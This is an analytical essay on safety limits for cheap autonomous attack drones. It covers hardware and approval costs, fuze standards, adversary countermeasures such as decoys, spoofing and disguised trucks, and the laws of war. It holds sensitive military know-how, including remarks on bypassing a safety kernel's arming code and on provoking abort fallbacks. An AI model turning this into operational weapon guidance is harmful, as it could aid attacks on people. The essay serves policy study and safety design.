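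The motor cut-off is harder to classify, because it protected people on the ground but also gave the enemy a way to bring the drone down. Locking the original version would have kept that weakness, while removing the cut-off caused injuries. It would be better to require an authenticated command, so that the pilot can still stop the motors but an enemy cannot fake the order. For the lost-link delay, a test authority could approve a range of values and let each unit choose within it. Crews would make their own changes unless such fixes arrived within weeks.

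Open-source licensing probably does not prevent a manufacturer from locking an autopilot's software against modification. GPLv3 requires sellers of some consumer products to give buyers whatever they need to install modified software. This rule covers goods that people normally buy for personal or household use, so it would probably not apply to a munition sold to an army, though a commenter in the forum thread *ArduPilot and DroneCode* argues that the licence deters companies worried about liability. The manufacturer would still have to give the army the source code, which could help army technicians find faults in the program even if they are not allowed to replace it.

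A lock on the flight controller cannot stop a determined workshop, because technicians who solder firing boards every day can replace the locked controller with an ordinary one in the same session. The lock can still prevent accidental changes and ensure that limits are removed only deliberately. If the launch registry issues its arming code only to a genuine kernel, a drone with a replacement board will also lack a valid entry, but a crew that has wired the warhead to bypass the kernel won't need the code. The army then has to rely on commanders to inspect the wiring and on crews to believe that the remaining limits are worth keeping.

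## What safety hardware and testing add to the cost of a cheap drone

Manufacturers and procurement officials, like crews, have a reason to leave safeguards out, because they have to pay for them. A part that would be a trivial expense on a combat aircraft can noticeably raise the price of a $400 drone. The cost of approving and testing software may matter more than the cost of parts, depending on how many drones it is spread across and how often the work has to be repeated.

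### What drones and their parts cost

Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* puts a Ukrainian FPV drone at about $400, though prices vary with equipment. vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $240 to $850) for models with 10-inch propellers.

The TFL-1 guidance module, which steers a drone through the last part of its attack, sells for around $70 according to DroneXL (2026), while UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the price as $100. In September 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy offered a drone with the module built in for 18,500 hryvnias, about $448. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reported the module maker's claim that it raised the cost of a drone by 10 per cent and made strikes two to four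 times as effective. These are a seller's figures, but they show that manufacturers accept a 10 per cent increase when they expect more hits.

American drones cost much more. The Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap attack drones, set its 2026 prices in advance. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists $4,500 for a long-range drone, $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $3,250 for the munition. American law bars cheap Chinese components from these drones, which explains part of the difference.

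The munition price covers the warhead, its connection to the drone and an electronic safe-and-arm device, which keeps the warhead from exploding until set conditions are met. The device alone appears to have no public price. The programme pays the same $3,250 for a training payload, which contains the device but no explosive, so the fixed price is a poor guide to what each part costs.

A spare microcontroller would cost at most $58, the price of a complete American flight-controller board that includes a processor, an accelerometer and a barometer (*The Unusual Machines Approach to Low-Cost Drones and Drone Components*, 2025). A second satellite receiver retails at $37 (The Drone Flight's *BZGNSS GPS Module BZ-121/181/251 Dual Protocol M10 Chip for FPV Drone*). At the cheapest end, a basic Ukrainian board for firing a warhead sells for 550 hryvnias, or about $13 (Flash Army's *IMPULSE" initiation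 board without battery*).

| Part | Price | Share of a $400 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic firing board | $13 | 3% |
| Second satellite receiver | $37 | 9% |
| Flight-controller board | $58 | 15% |
| Terminal-guidance module | $70–100 | 18–25% |
| American munition with safe-and-arm device | $3,250 | More than 800% |

The flight-controller board may be better value for a geofence than the second receiver, because spoofing does not affect the board's accelerometer and barometer. However, sensors at this price drift quickly.

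### What extra weight costs

Safety hardware also takes up payload. The Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian drone that carries the TFL-1, can strike at 15 km with a 4 kg warhead or 30 km with a 1 kg warhead, according to specifications that DroneXL cites. If range falls evenly with weight, each extra 100 g shortens the range by about half a kilometre.

An add-on autopilot with its own AI computer weighs about that much (DroneXL (2026)). NASA's Safeguard, at an estimated 230 g, would reduce range by a little over a kilometre. A bare microcontroller board of 10 g would reduce it by about 50 m, which a crew would hardly notice. Added weight matters more on small drones. The American close-quarters drone may carry a warhead of only 500 g, so adding 100 g of electronics without reducing range could mean making the warhead a fifth lighter.

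### What military fuze standards demand

A fuze controls when a warhead explodes. The American fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one of those conditions must occur only once launch has begun. The fuze must also stay unarmed until the weapon is a safe distance from its crew. Before the arming sequence starts, the chance of accidental arming or detonation must be no more than one in a million. Confirming that rate through trials alone would take about three million successes, so designers have to rely largely on engineering analysis.

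Older fuzes keep a physical barrier between a sensitive detonator and the main charge. Electronic devices can omit the barrier if they use an explosive that is very hard to set off. PacSci EMC's *Electronic Safe and Arm Device* describes one that needs a pulse of more than 1,000 amperes, which drives a tiny flyer into the explosive at over 3,000 metres per second. Three electronic switches must operate before the firing capacitor can charge. Two simply close. The third is "dynamic", which normally means it must keep switching on and off, so a fault that leaves it stuck in either position does not charge the capacitor.

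The standard is not well suited to drones. An artillery shell accelerates violently and usually spins when fired, and neither happens by accident in storage. A quadcopter takes off so gently that a ride in a truck may produce similar readings. NextGenDefense describes a device from the Emirati company EDGE that uses inertial measurements to block arming until set conditions are met. EDGE expects production to begin in early 2027.

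Designers could instead combine several weaker signs of flight, such as a pin that the crew removes at launch, a minimum height and sustained motion. The safe-and-arm device should detect these itself, so that one bad update cannot release two supposedly independent safety features.

### How the United States and Ukraine have adapted

The American programme turned fuze safety into a short list of functions for small drones. Under the Drone Dominance Program's rules for a 2026 warhead competition, every payload needs at least:

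- a visible indicator of whether it is safe or armed;
- a timer that prevents arming too close to the crew;
- arming by command;
- logic that ends the mission or permanently disables the fuze;
- detonation on impact or by command.

Redundant timers and built-in tests are desirable extras. Most of the list protects the people who launch the drone, and none of it concerns where or what the drone may attack. The rules also don't specify which computer may send the arming command, so a payload could comply with them and still fail the no-bypass condition.

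Before the programme's second main competition, held in 2026, each lethal payload needed approval from the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review or a waiver. The reviewers rely mainly on a safety data package, which a DoD guide defines as a detailed safety study of the weapon. The programme values the review and related safety releases at about $500,000 per vendor and allows about 45 days for the evaluation. It offered to pay that cost for the winning payload makers, who still had to supply ten live and ten training payloads of each type. At the programme's fixed price, those 20 payloads would be worth $65,000.

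The reviewers assess each payload together with the drone that carries it, so every new pairing can mean more work, which the programme identifies as a bottleneck. As one response, officials narrowed 17 vendors to five preferred suppliers, partly based on how well their payloads worked with different safe-and-arm devices (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*).

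Common connections are another response. The US Army is developing a safe-and-arm device called HEX that identifies the installed warhead and adjusts its safety settings to match (Barth (2026), in *Drone Dominance 'R' Us*). If HEX also passed the warhead's identity to the safety kernel, the kernel could adjust its boundary margin. The third phase of the Drone Dominance programme, opened in September 2026, lists a document titled "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" (NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*), so software is now a separate subject in the safety process.

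Ukraine has put cheap, partial protection on far more drones. The $13 board offers several ways to trigger a warhead, including a timer, but there is no public evidence that boards at this price meet MIL-STD-1316. Vyriy's factory-made board offers more protection, with an arming delay and a 48-hour self-destruct. dev.ua reports that the company also seals the electronics against moisture. This inexpensive step helps prevent short circuits in a board connected to a detonator.

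### An illustration of costs paid once and costs paid repeatedly

Each drone needs its own hardware, but many drones can share one approval. If *h* is the cost of the added hardware, *A* the cost of one approval, *k* the number of approvals a year and *N* the number of drones built that year, then:

> added cost per drone = *h* + *kA*/*N*

No public figure appears to exist for the cost of approving a safety kernel on a cheap drone, so the figures here are assumptions. A $20 part would add 5 per cent to the price of a $400 drone. If one approval costs $3 million and the manufacturer builds 100,000 drones a year, the approval adds $30 per drone. If the army repeats the approval for 12 updates a year, the approvals add $360 per drone, nearly the price of the drone.

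Volume matters as much as the number of updates. The table leaves out the $20 part.

| Drones built in a year | One approval | Twelve approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $600 | $7,200 |
| 50,000 | $60 | $720 |
| 100,000 | $30 | $360 |
| 1,000,000 | $3 | $36 |

Approving a fixed envelope once avoids most of the repeated cost. If the manufacturer building 100,000 drones spends $100,000 testing how well each of the 12 updates chooses targets, that testing adds $12 per drone. The part and the single approval bring the total to $62, or about 16 per cent of the drone's price. This saving depends on $100,000 being enough to test each update adequately. At $400 per drone, that sum covers 250 flights that end in a crash, with nothing left to pay the people running them, so most of the testing would have to use recorded images, simulation or drones that land safely.

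The assumed $3 million is not excessive. By the earlier estimate, confirming a breach rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 flights. If every flight destroyed a $400 drone, the drones alone would cost $1.2 million.

The American safety review provides a real figure for comparison, $500,000, although it covers explosive safety rather than a whole envelope. Spread over 4,000 drones, the smallest order in the second phase, that comes to $125 each. This is less than 2 per cent of the price of an American drone with its munition, but 31 per cent of the price of a $400 drone. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. One review shared across all 60,000 would cost about $8 per drone.

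Money may also be easier to find than time. With a three-week update cycle, developers would produce two newer versions during a 45-day review. The programme's plans for its third phase call for this kind of speed, with companies adapting their drones in weeks rather than months.

### Whether expendable weapons can afford safeguards

Some soldiers and manufacturers may argue that a drone built to fly once should not have to carry equipment designed for aircraft. The US Army's 101st Airborne Division builds its own drone for about $740 and treats it like ammunition rather than property that soldiers must account for (DroneXL (2025)). This makes sense for training, because soldiers learn faster if they can crash a drone without being held responsible for the loss.

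But ammunition has safety devices too. An artillery shell is used only once, yet armies still require its fuze to stay safe in storage, in transport and near the gun. They do so to protect the people around the shell, largely regardless of its price. The same reasoning applies to a drone with a warhead.

Several useful limits also need almost no hardware. A kernel with a clock can enforce a search deadline, and the resistor and capacitor that drain a firing circuit cost cents. If the $13 board can trigger a warhead by timer, a board at a similar price could plausibly use a timer to disable one. Engineers still have to design and test these functions, but they can do that once and then keep the functions unchanged.

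Accidents to a unit's own soldiers strengthen the case for safety hardware. Fitting a $20 part to 100,000 drones costs $2 million. If the part prevented ten deaths, that would be $200,000 per life saved, without counting any injuries, equipment damage and time spent training replacements that it also prevented. Nobody has published the accident rates needed to say whether ten is realistic.

A safeguard can also pay for itself if it keeps drones from being wasted on the wrong targets. If a drone costs $400 and 40 of every 100 hit a worthwhile target, each success costs $1,000 in drones. Adding a $20 part to each drone raises that to $1,050, but the part breaks even if it increases the successes from 40 to 42. A check that made drones pass over decoys or burnt-out vehicles and keep searching might achieve this.

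If the check instead wrongly blocks a tenth of the attacks that would have succeeded, successes fall from 40 to 36 and each one costs about $1,167. Most of the increase comes from the lost attacks, not the price of the part. A manufacturer trying to make a safeguard affordable should therefore focus more on reducing false rejections than on saving a few dollars on the processor.

Scarce parts are a better reason than price to be cautious about adding safety hardware. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that after more than five months, companies had delivered only 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and three of the 11 companies had finished. He thinks the likely cause is a shortage of permitted components, including sensors, computer chips and navigation systems. A safety kernel needs some of the same components. If a factory has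 10,000 processors and puts two in every drone, it can build only 5,000 drones, however cheap the second processor is. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a simpler, more widely available chip for the kernel.

In the programme's second phase, a manufacturer that delivers more than five months after the order loses 20 per cent of the payment. That is $1,550 on a long-range drone with its munition, many times the cost of the $20 part. A company already close to the deadline therefore has a strong incentive to skip an optional month of testing. A month's delay can also leave a unit at the front without drones, and its soldiers may be in more danger from the shortage than from an imperfect fuze.

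Approval is most difficult for small manufacturers. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, and together they can build over 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The average is about 50,000 per company, but the companies range from large factories to small specialists. A workshop that builds 5,000 drones a year could not pay $600 per drone for an approval, and may have nobody who knows how to prepare the evidence.

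A manufacturer could, however, buy an approved board. If a government or a large supplier paid $3 million to approve one board and manufacturers fitted it to 8 million drones, the approval would cost about 38 cents per drone. The TFL-1 suggests that such a market could work, since DroneXL cites reporting that Ukrainian factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones every month. Arming delays and time limits would be easiest to transfer between drones. A geofence would need more work on each model because turning distance depends on speed and weight. A design fault in a shared board would affect every manufacturer that used it, so thorough testing is easiest to justify for this component.

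## How an opponent can exploit known limits

An opponent has plenty of time to study a limit that stays the same through every update. If the mission software changes every three weeks, what the enemy has learned about this month's classifier may be useless next month, but a ban on attacking near hospitals or searching for more than 20 minutes may stay in place for years.

### How a limit becomes known

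Wreckage can reveal a limit directly, as the Zaporizhzhia drone's unencrypted code did. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists have also analysed intercepted V2U drones.

Encryption makes a wreck less informative, but an opponent can still observe how the weapon behaves. If observers watch 15 munitions and all of them stop searching within 20 minutes, then by the earlier rule for testing they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in five searches for longer.

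Governments also announce limits themselves, to reassure the public or answer accusations. The United States did this in Vietnam, and its opponent took advantage.

### Sheltering where the weapon may not go

Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, is a well-documented case. Its limits were orders to pilots rather than software locks, but they resembled geofences and target lists. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) describes restricted areas extending 30 miles around Hanoi and 10 miles around Haiphong, where every target needed White House approval. Smaller prohibited areas, extending 10 and 4 miles around the same cities, had stricter rules.

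Pilots could not attack anti-aircraft missile sites in the prohibited areas. The missiles had a range of 17 nautical miles, so a site near the edge of Hanoi's prohibited area could threaten aircraft more than 25 miles from the city centre. Elsewhere in the restricted areas, pilots could attack a site that was preparing to fire unless it was in a populated area. The North Vietnamese learned of this exception and put sites in or beside populated areas whenever they could. By the end of 1965, American aircraft had located 56 missile sites, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*.

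The Johnson administration also insisted publicly that it would not bomb the dikes that protected the Red River delta from flooding. According to Parks, the North Vietnamese responded by placing more anti-aircraft guns on the dikes and storing fuel drums along them.

Parks strongly criticizes the restrictions and argues that the law of war required very few of them. An extract in Perlego's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, however, says the zones kept many civilians safe while making many military facilities invulnerable.

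The size of a zone greatly affects how much it can shelter. A circle with a radius of 30 miles covers about 2,800 square miles, enough for a whole air-defence network. A stay-out zone that extends 500 m from a hospital covers less than one square kilometre. An enemy could hide a few vehicles there, but not an army's supply system.

### Waiting until the search ends

A convoy that knows a munition will search for only 20 minutes can stay under cover for that long and then drive on. No public report appears to document an army doing this against an autonomous weapon, but the tactic needs no technology and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

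The attacker can launch munitions in succession. Three 20-minute searches would cover an hour but triple the expected number of wrong attacks in the earlier example, from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Disguising real targets

A target whitelist gives opponents a reason to make their vehicles look like something else. In mid-2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their bodies, wheels and tyres. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, thinks the aim is to keep image-recognition software from identifying them. Russia had already covered parked bombers with old tyres. An American military technologist said in 2024 that many computer vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

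Nobody has shown that the paint works. It makes a truck more conspicuous to people and may have little effect on infrared cameras. Newdick also points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. Experts cited by Chapple in *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to be effective only briefly.

A civilian appearance is a more lasting disguise, because developers can't simply train the drone to attack everything that looks civilian. Russian forces have hidden plastic fuel tanks in grain trucks, under grain and tarpaulins, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian strikes emptied Russia’s refineries* (2026). Militarnyi's *Russians Use Civilian Cars to Deliver Fuel to Frontline Troops* describes an army truck in Crimea that had fresh blue paint and the cargo bed of a civilian dump truck but still had military number plates.

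These disguises could defeat a capability Ukrainians have advertised. A source in The Counteroffensive's *How Ukraine is cutting off Russia’s land corridor to Crimea* says a "target library" lets drones pick out one military truck in a civilian convoy. If the truck looks exactly like the others, the software can't distinguish it.

### Making worthless or protected objects look like targets

Decoys work the other way, by resembling something on the list. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that half of the drones in Russian swarms are unarmed decoys. They are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that makes them look like an armed Shahed on radar. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded in part with the Sting, a $2,500 interceptor drone. It can use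 three Stings against a decoy that costs close to $10,000 and still spend less than Russia.

Both sides also use decoys on the ground. In August 2026 the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* described a drone operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of them real. The others were heat sources, false transmitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian forces were placing easily visible dummy weapons near real equipment that they had hidden much better. Russia has also put dummy soldiers in trenches (Miller 2026, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*).

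These cases mostly involve human operators or air defences. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, acknowledges that he has proposed their effect on automated classifiers but has not observed it.

A good decoy gets past a whitelist because the classifier gives it a permitted label. It can also use up one of the engagements a cap allows, since a single-use drone that hits a plywood launcher cannot attack the real one. If half of the hits in the earlier cost example were on decoys, the cost of each hit on a real target would double to $2,000.

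An opponent could also make a protected object look like a target. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from many angles, with about 90 per cent certainty. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) warns that an army could use similar patterns to draw fire towards civilians, to discredit its enemy or to divert shots from its own troops. There appears to be no confirmed case of this with an autonomous weapon. Kwik gives an example of diversion during the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

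### Provoking the fallback

An opponent can stop an attack by making a weapon abort, without destroying it. North Vietnamese fighters and missiles often forced American pilots to drop their bombs early so that they could take evasive action. Parks believes that some of those bombs fell on the dikes. Aborting ended the attack but could itself cause damage.

Opponents can try to stop an autonomous weapon by faking any condition that makes it abort. They can spoof navigation signals so that a munition appears to have left its geofence. Kwik imagines a weapon that cancels an attack when it detects too many civilians, and an opponent who makes the weapon's software detect dozens of people who aren't there.

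Under the earlier rule that a munition should not simply resume attacking after an abort, a single false alarm can put it out of action. If a hundred munitions run the same software, an opponent may be able to trigger the same false alarm in all of them.

When a drone costs $400, losing an attack is usually better than weakening the rule. Designers should also assume that the enemy will choose where the drone switches to its fallback, which may be over a town.

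### Ruses, perfidy and human shields

The law allows much of this deception. The ICRC defines ruses of war as acts that mislead an adversary without breaking humanitarian law or abusing the adversary's trust in the law's protections. Examples include camouflage, decoys and false information, so striped trucks and plywood launchers are lawful.

Perfidy abuses an adversary's trust in the protections of the law of war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by falsely inviting them to believe that the law protects someone. Soldiers who pretend to be civilians to get close to a drone crew and shoot them commit perfidy. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, explains that the deception must result in death or injury or, on a broader view, capture.

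This prohibition probably does not cover hiding fuel in a grain truck, because the disguise protects the fuel and does not itself kill, injure or capture anyone. Lawyers disagree about how far an army may go in disguising military objects as civilian ones. Even if the disguise is lawful, it endangers the drivers of real grain trucks.

The law prohibits using protected people as human shields to deter attacks on soldiers or military objectives. Placing a missile battery beside homes for that purpose would violate this rule. Parks holds the defender solely responsible for civilian casualties that result from such placement. Kwik is stricter on the attacker, noting that the defender's countermeasures do not reduce the attacker's duties to distinguish targets and take precautions.

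It is less clear how these rules apply when only a machine is deceived. Kwik leans towards the view that perfidy requires deceiving a human, since a machine only carries out its programming. He also doubts that making software detect imaginary civilians amounts to human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. He accepts that both sides have reasonable arguments.

Deceiving a weapon can also count as an attack. Kwik argues that an army attacks civilians if it deliberately redirects a weapon towards them, and that foreseeable harm can make the redirection an attack even without that intent. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that deflecting a weapon without directing it at another target may not be an attack.

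### Keeping settings secret and varying them

A government can publish the kinds of limit it uses without publishing every setting. It could announce that all its loitering munitions have a search deadline, for example, but keep the number of minutes secret. Outsiders could then ask whether each weapon has the limit, and a confidential inspection could check the value. If the setting changes between missions, a captured munition reveals only an old one. Keeping a stay-out zone around a hospital secret has little value, because the enemy already knows where the hospital is.

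Varying a setting can help when an opponent would otherwise plan around it. Suppose a convoy hides when it spots a munition that will search for either 20 or 40 minutes. The convoy loses 2 points if it waits the extra 20 minutes and 10 points if the munition attacks it. Assume the munition always finds a convoy that moves during the search. The table shows the convoy's loss.

| | Convoy moves after 20 minutes | Convoy waits 40 minutes |
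|---|---|---|
| Search lasts 20 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| Search lasts 40 minutes | 10 | 2 |

If every search lasts 20 minutes, the convoy moves after 20 minutes and loses nothing. If a share *p* of searches lasts 40 minutes, a convoy that still moves after 20 loses an average of 10*p*, so it does better to wait once *p* is above 0.2. Making one search in four last 40 minutes is therefore enough to delay every convoy that makes this calculation.

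Longer searches put more civilians at risk. By the earlier estimate, a weapon that can attack repeatedly averages 0.3 wrong attacks in a 20-minute search and 0.6 in a 40-minute one. Over 100 missions, it would make 30 wrong attacks if every search lasted 20 minutes, about 38 if one in four lasted 40, and 60 if all did. Varying the search time is much less harmful than always searching for 40 minutes, but the army would have to show that delaying the convoys justifies about eight more wrong attacks than if it always searched for 20.

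Varying the search time has no effect on a convoy that isn't watching for munitions, and doesn't help much against one that loses little by waiting. If the munition would find a moving convoy only half the time, more than 40 per cent of searches would have to be long for the convoy to prefer waiting. A convoy that always waits for the longest approved search time will still escape.

Varying the setting also makes the weapon less predictable for its own side. Friendly troops must stay out of the area for 40 minutes after every launch, unless someone tells them the setting for that mission. Testers must approve the whole range of settings, including the most dangerous one. The planning software should choose the setting at random, since an opponent could learn a regular rotation. The launch registry should record the setting used.

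Commanders should be able to tighten some limits but not loosen them. For example, a commander may enlarge a hospital's stay-out zone but should never reduce it below the approved minimum, even if that means forgoing some attacks.

### Pressure to change the limit

When an opponent exploits a limit, developers may be able to respond without changing it. For example, they can retrain a classifier to recognise striped trucks and release it as an ordinary update to the mission software. Military fuel carried in grain trucks is harder to deal with, because the easiest way to stop it is to widen the whitelist of targets. If one grain truck in 20 carries military fuel, adding "grain truck" to the whitelist would produce about 19 wrong attacks for each correct one.

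Human targeting decisions in Ukraine have come under similar pressure. In June 2026 Robert Brovdi, Ukraine's drone commander, said that Ukraine would not strike directly at civilians, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026). Russia had accused Ukraine of killing dozens of civilians in occupied areas. In July he declared that Russian truck drivers moving cargo through the land corridor to Crimea were legitimate targets, and said that more than 360 had been hit in a week, according to Euromaidan Press. The published reports do not show how many were carrying military supplies.

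Sanctuaries create the same pressure. Time's *Winter War* reported General MacArthur's complaint during the Korean War that enemy forces were massing behind the "privileged sanctuary" of the Manchurian border. In November 1950, American officials were considering letting pilots chase attacking aircraft across that border. Johnson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records French concern that Washington might decide this without consulting the United Nations.

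An update that widens the envelope should therefore need approval from whoever controls the safety kernel, even if developers present it as a fix for a countermeasure. Sometimes a different weapon can overcome the countermeasure without a wider envelope. In 1972 American aircraft finally attacked the guns on North Vietnam's dikes, using napalm, cluster bombs and gunfire. According to Parks, these weapons worked against the crews and equipment without damaging the dikes' structure.

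## Why a bounded weapon may still break the laws of war

Parks thought that most of the limits on American pilots over North Vietnam went beyond what the law of war required. Limits can also fall short of the law, so a weapon that obeys every limit in its safety kernel can still make an unlawful attack. The limits restrict where, when and what it attacks, but legality also depends on who is nearby and how much the target matters at that moment.

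### The argument that limits secure compliance

A commander who relies on limits might reason as follows:

1. I know what is in the area and what will be there until the search ends.
2. Only military objects of the listed class are there.
3. The weapon stays within its limits.
4. Therefore, every attack it makes will be lawful.

Engineers can support the third premise with the proofs and tests described earlier. The first two concern a particular place at a particular time, so verifying the kernel does not support them. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a military object can contain people whom the law protects, such as wounded soldiers.

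### A radar-hunting weapon over open sea

The argument nearly succeeds for a weapon like the Harpy that searches open water for the fire-control radars of enemy warships. There are few civilians away from shipping lanes, and a patrol aircraft can locate the ships in the area before launch. Merchant ships carry navigation radars but not fire-control radars. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the Harpy confirms its target by the same feature that defines the permitted category. The weapon also aborts automatically if the radar stops transmitting.

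Even here, the first premise takes some effort to establish. Suppose the weapon searches a square 20 km across for 30 minutes. A warship moving at 30 knots covers about 28 km in that time, so a neutral frigate with the same model of radar could start well outside the square and enter it during the search. To rule this out, the commander has to know about every ship within 28 km of the square, which expands the area to watch from 400 km² to about 5,000 km². A navy could plausibly do this. The remaining risk is that the weapon attacks a crew that has surrendered but left its radar on.

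### What the law requires of an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. A separate body of law governs fighting between ships, but it also limits attacks to military objectives.

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, armed forces may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, which include those not directed at a specific military objective and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Geofences and time limits help most with the requirement to limit an attack's effects. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would similarly have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could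 not be anticipated and limited.

However, a boundary does not make everything inside it a lawful target. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. His defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges rejected this argument and held that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

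The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, applies once the target is a military objective. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a careful commander whose attack goes wrong has not necessarily broken the rule.

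Countries differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. On a mostly civilian road, 49 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example were right, so an alarm there would narrowly fail even the Norwegian test. Where half the vehicles were armoured, 98 per cent were right. A confidence threshold locked into the kernel therefore cannot guarantee a legal level of certainty, because the chance that an alarm is right depends on the surrounding traffic. Sari favours a flexible standard that weighs the military advantage against the risk of a mistake.

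### Four unlawful attacks inside the limits

Suppose a loitering munition searches a stretch of farmland for armoured vehicles and military trucks. It stays inside its geofence, finishes on time and identifies every vehicle type correctly. It could still make any of these attacks:

| Situation | Why the limits permit an attack | Why the attack may be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| An armoured vehicle is beside a full bus | The vehicle is on the list | The harm to passengers may be excessive |
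| A tank crew is surrendering | The tank is still a tank | The law protects people who surrender |
| A military truck is carrying wounded soldiers | The truck is on the list | The law protects the wounded and medical transport |
| Civilians arrive after launch | The boundary and deadline are the same | The attacker must cancel if the harm becomes excessive |

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking people if the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that they have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. If a tank's crew surrenders, the tank remains a military objective, so the weapon could lawfully destroy it once the crew had moved safely away. But even a perfect classifier of vehicle types would not detect the surrender.

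Sari cites a 2025 book in which Damian Copeland argues that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" in these rules imply human cognition. On that view, a state could decide that a person must perform or directly control the functions those rules govern. Sari replies that a weapon can follow the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. That reply is stronger for doubt about the type of vehicle than for surrender, because the software must first be able to detect surrender.

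Soldiers too badly wounded to fight are protected as long as they don't try to. A truck assigned exclusively to carrying them counts as medical transport, even if the assignment is temporary. A red cross makes the truck easier to recognise, but the truck is protected even without one.

From above, an unmarked truck carrying wounded soldiers may look exactly like one carrying ammunition, so the kernel must permit attacks on both or neither. The attacker may have an excuse if nobody could feasibly have known about the wounded. The excuse is weaker if a reconnaissance drone had filmed soldiers loading stretchers and nobody passed on the information.

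Civilians may enter the geofence after launch. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers about 17 km in 20 minutes, so to be sure that no civilians will arrive during the search, the commander would have to account for traffic across a much larger area than the geofence encloses. This is harder on land than at sea, where no buildings or trees hide approaching traffic.

Verification must also continue until the attack. Sari notes that Danish and Norwegian military manuals explicitly state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfill the duty to verify. If a bus appears, a commander can recall a munition that has a working radio link. Without a link, only the weapon's own sensors and software can stop the attack.

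### Why proportionality does not fit in a fixed limit

Suppose the bus has 40 passengers and is 15 metres from the armoured vehicle. If the vehicle is an empty troop carrier awaiting repair, killing the passengers to destroy it would almost certainly be excessive. If it is a missile launcher about to fire on a crowded city, the attack might be lawful. Whether the attack is lawful depends partly on events elsewhere in the war, which the munition's camera cannot record.

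Engineers could add a limit that blocks an attack if the expected civilian harm, *H*, exceeds a fixed maximum, *c*. But the law compares *H* with the anticipated military advantage, *A*, and the kernel checks only whether:

> *H* ≤ *c*

This check guarantees proportionality only if *c* is not excessive even for the least valuable target the weapon might attack. Destroying a disabled tank far from the fighting may bring almost no advantage, so *c* has to be close to zero. The check would then also block attacks on valuable targets that proportionality would allow.

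Sari argues that nobody can fully assess proportionality before the weapon has chosen a particular target, and describes three ways to deal with this:

- **Ask a person.** The weapon sends sensor data to an operator, who makes the assessment. This requires a radio link and slows the attack.
- **Delegate the assessment to the weapon.** Sari finds near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the judgement it requires.
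- **Disengage when civilians are at risk.** This is like setting *c* to zero. It demands less of the technology but severely limits the weapon's usefulness.

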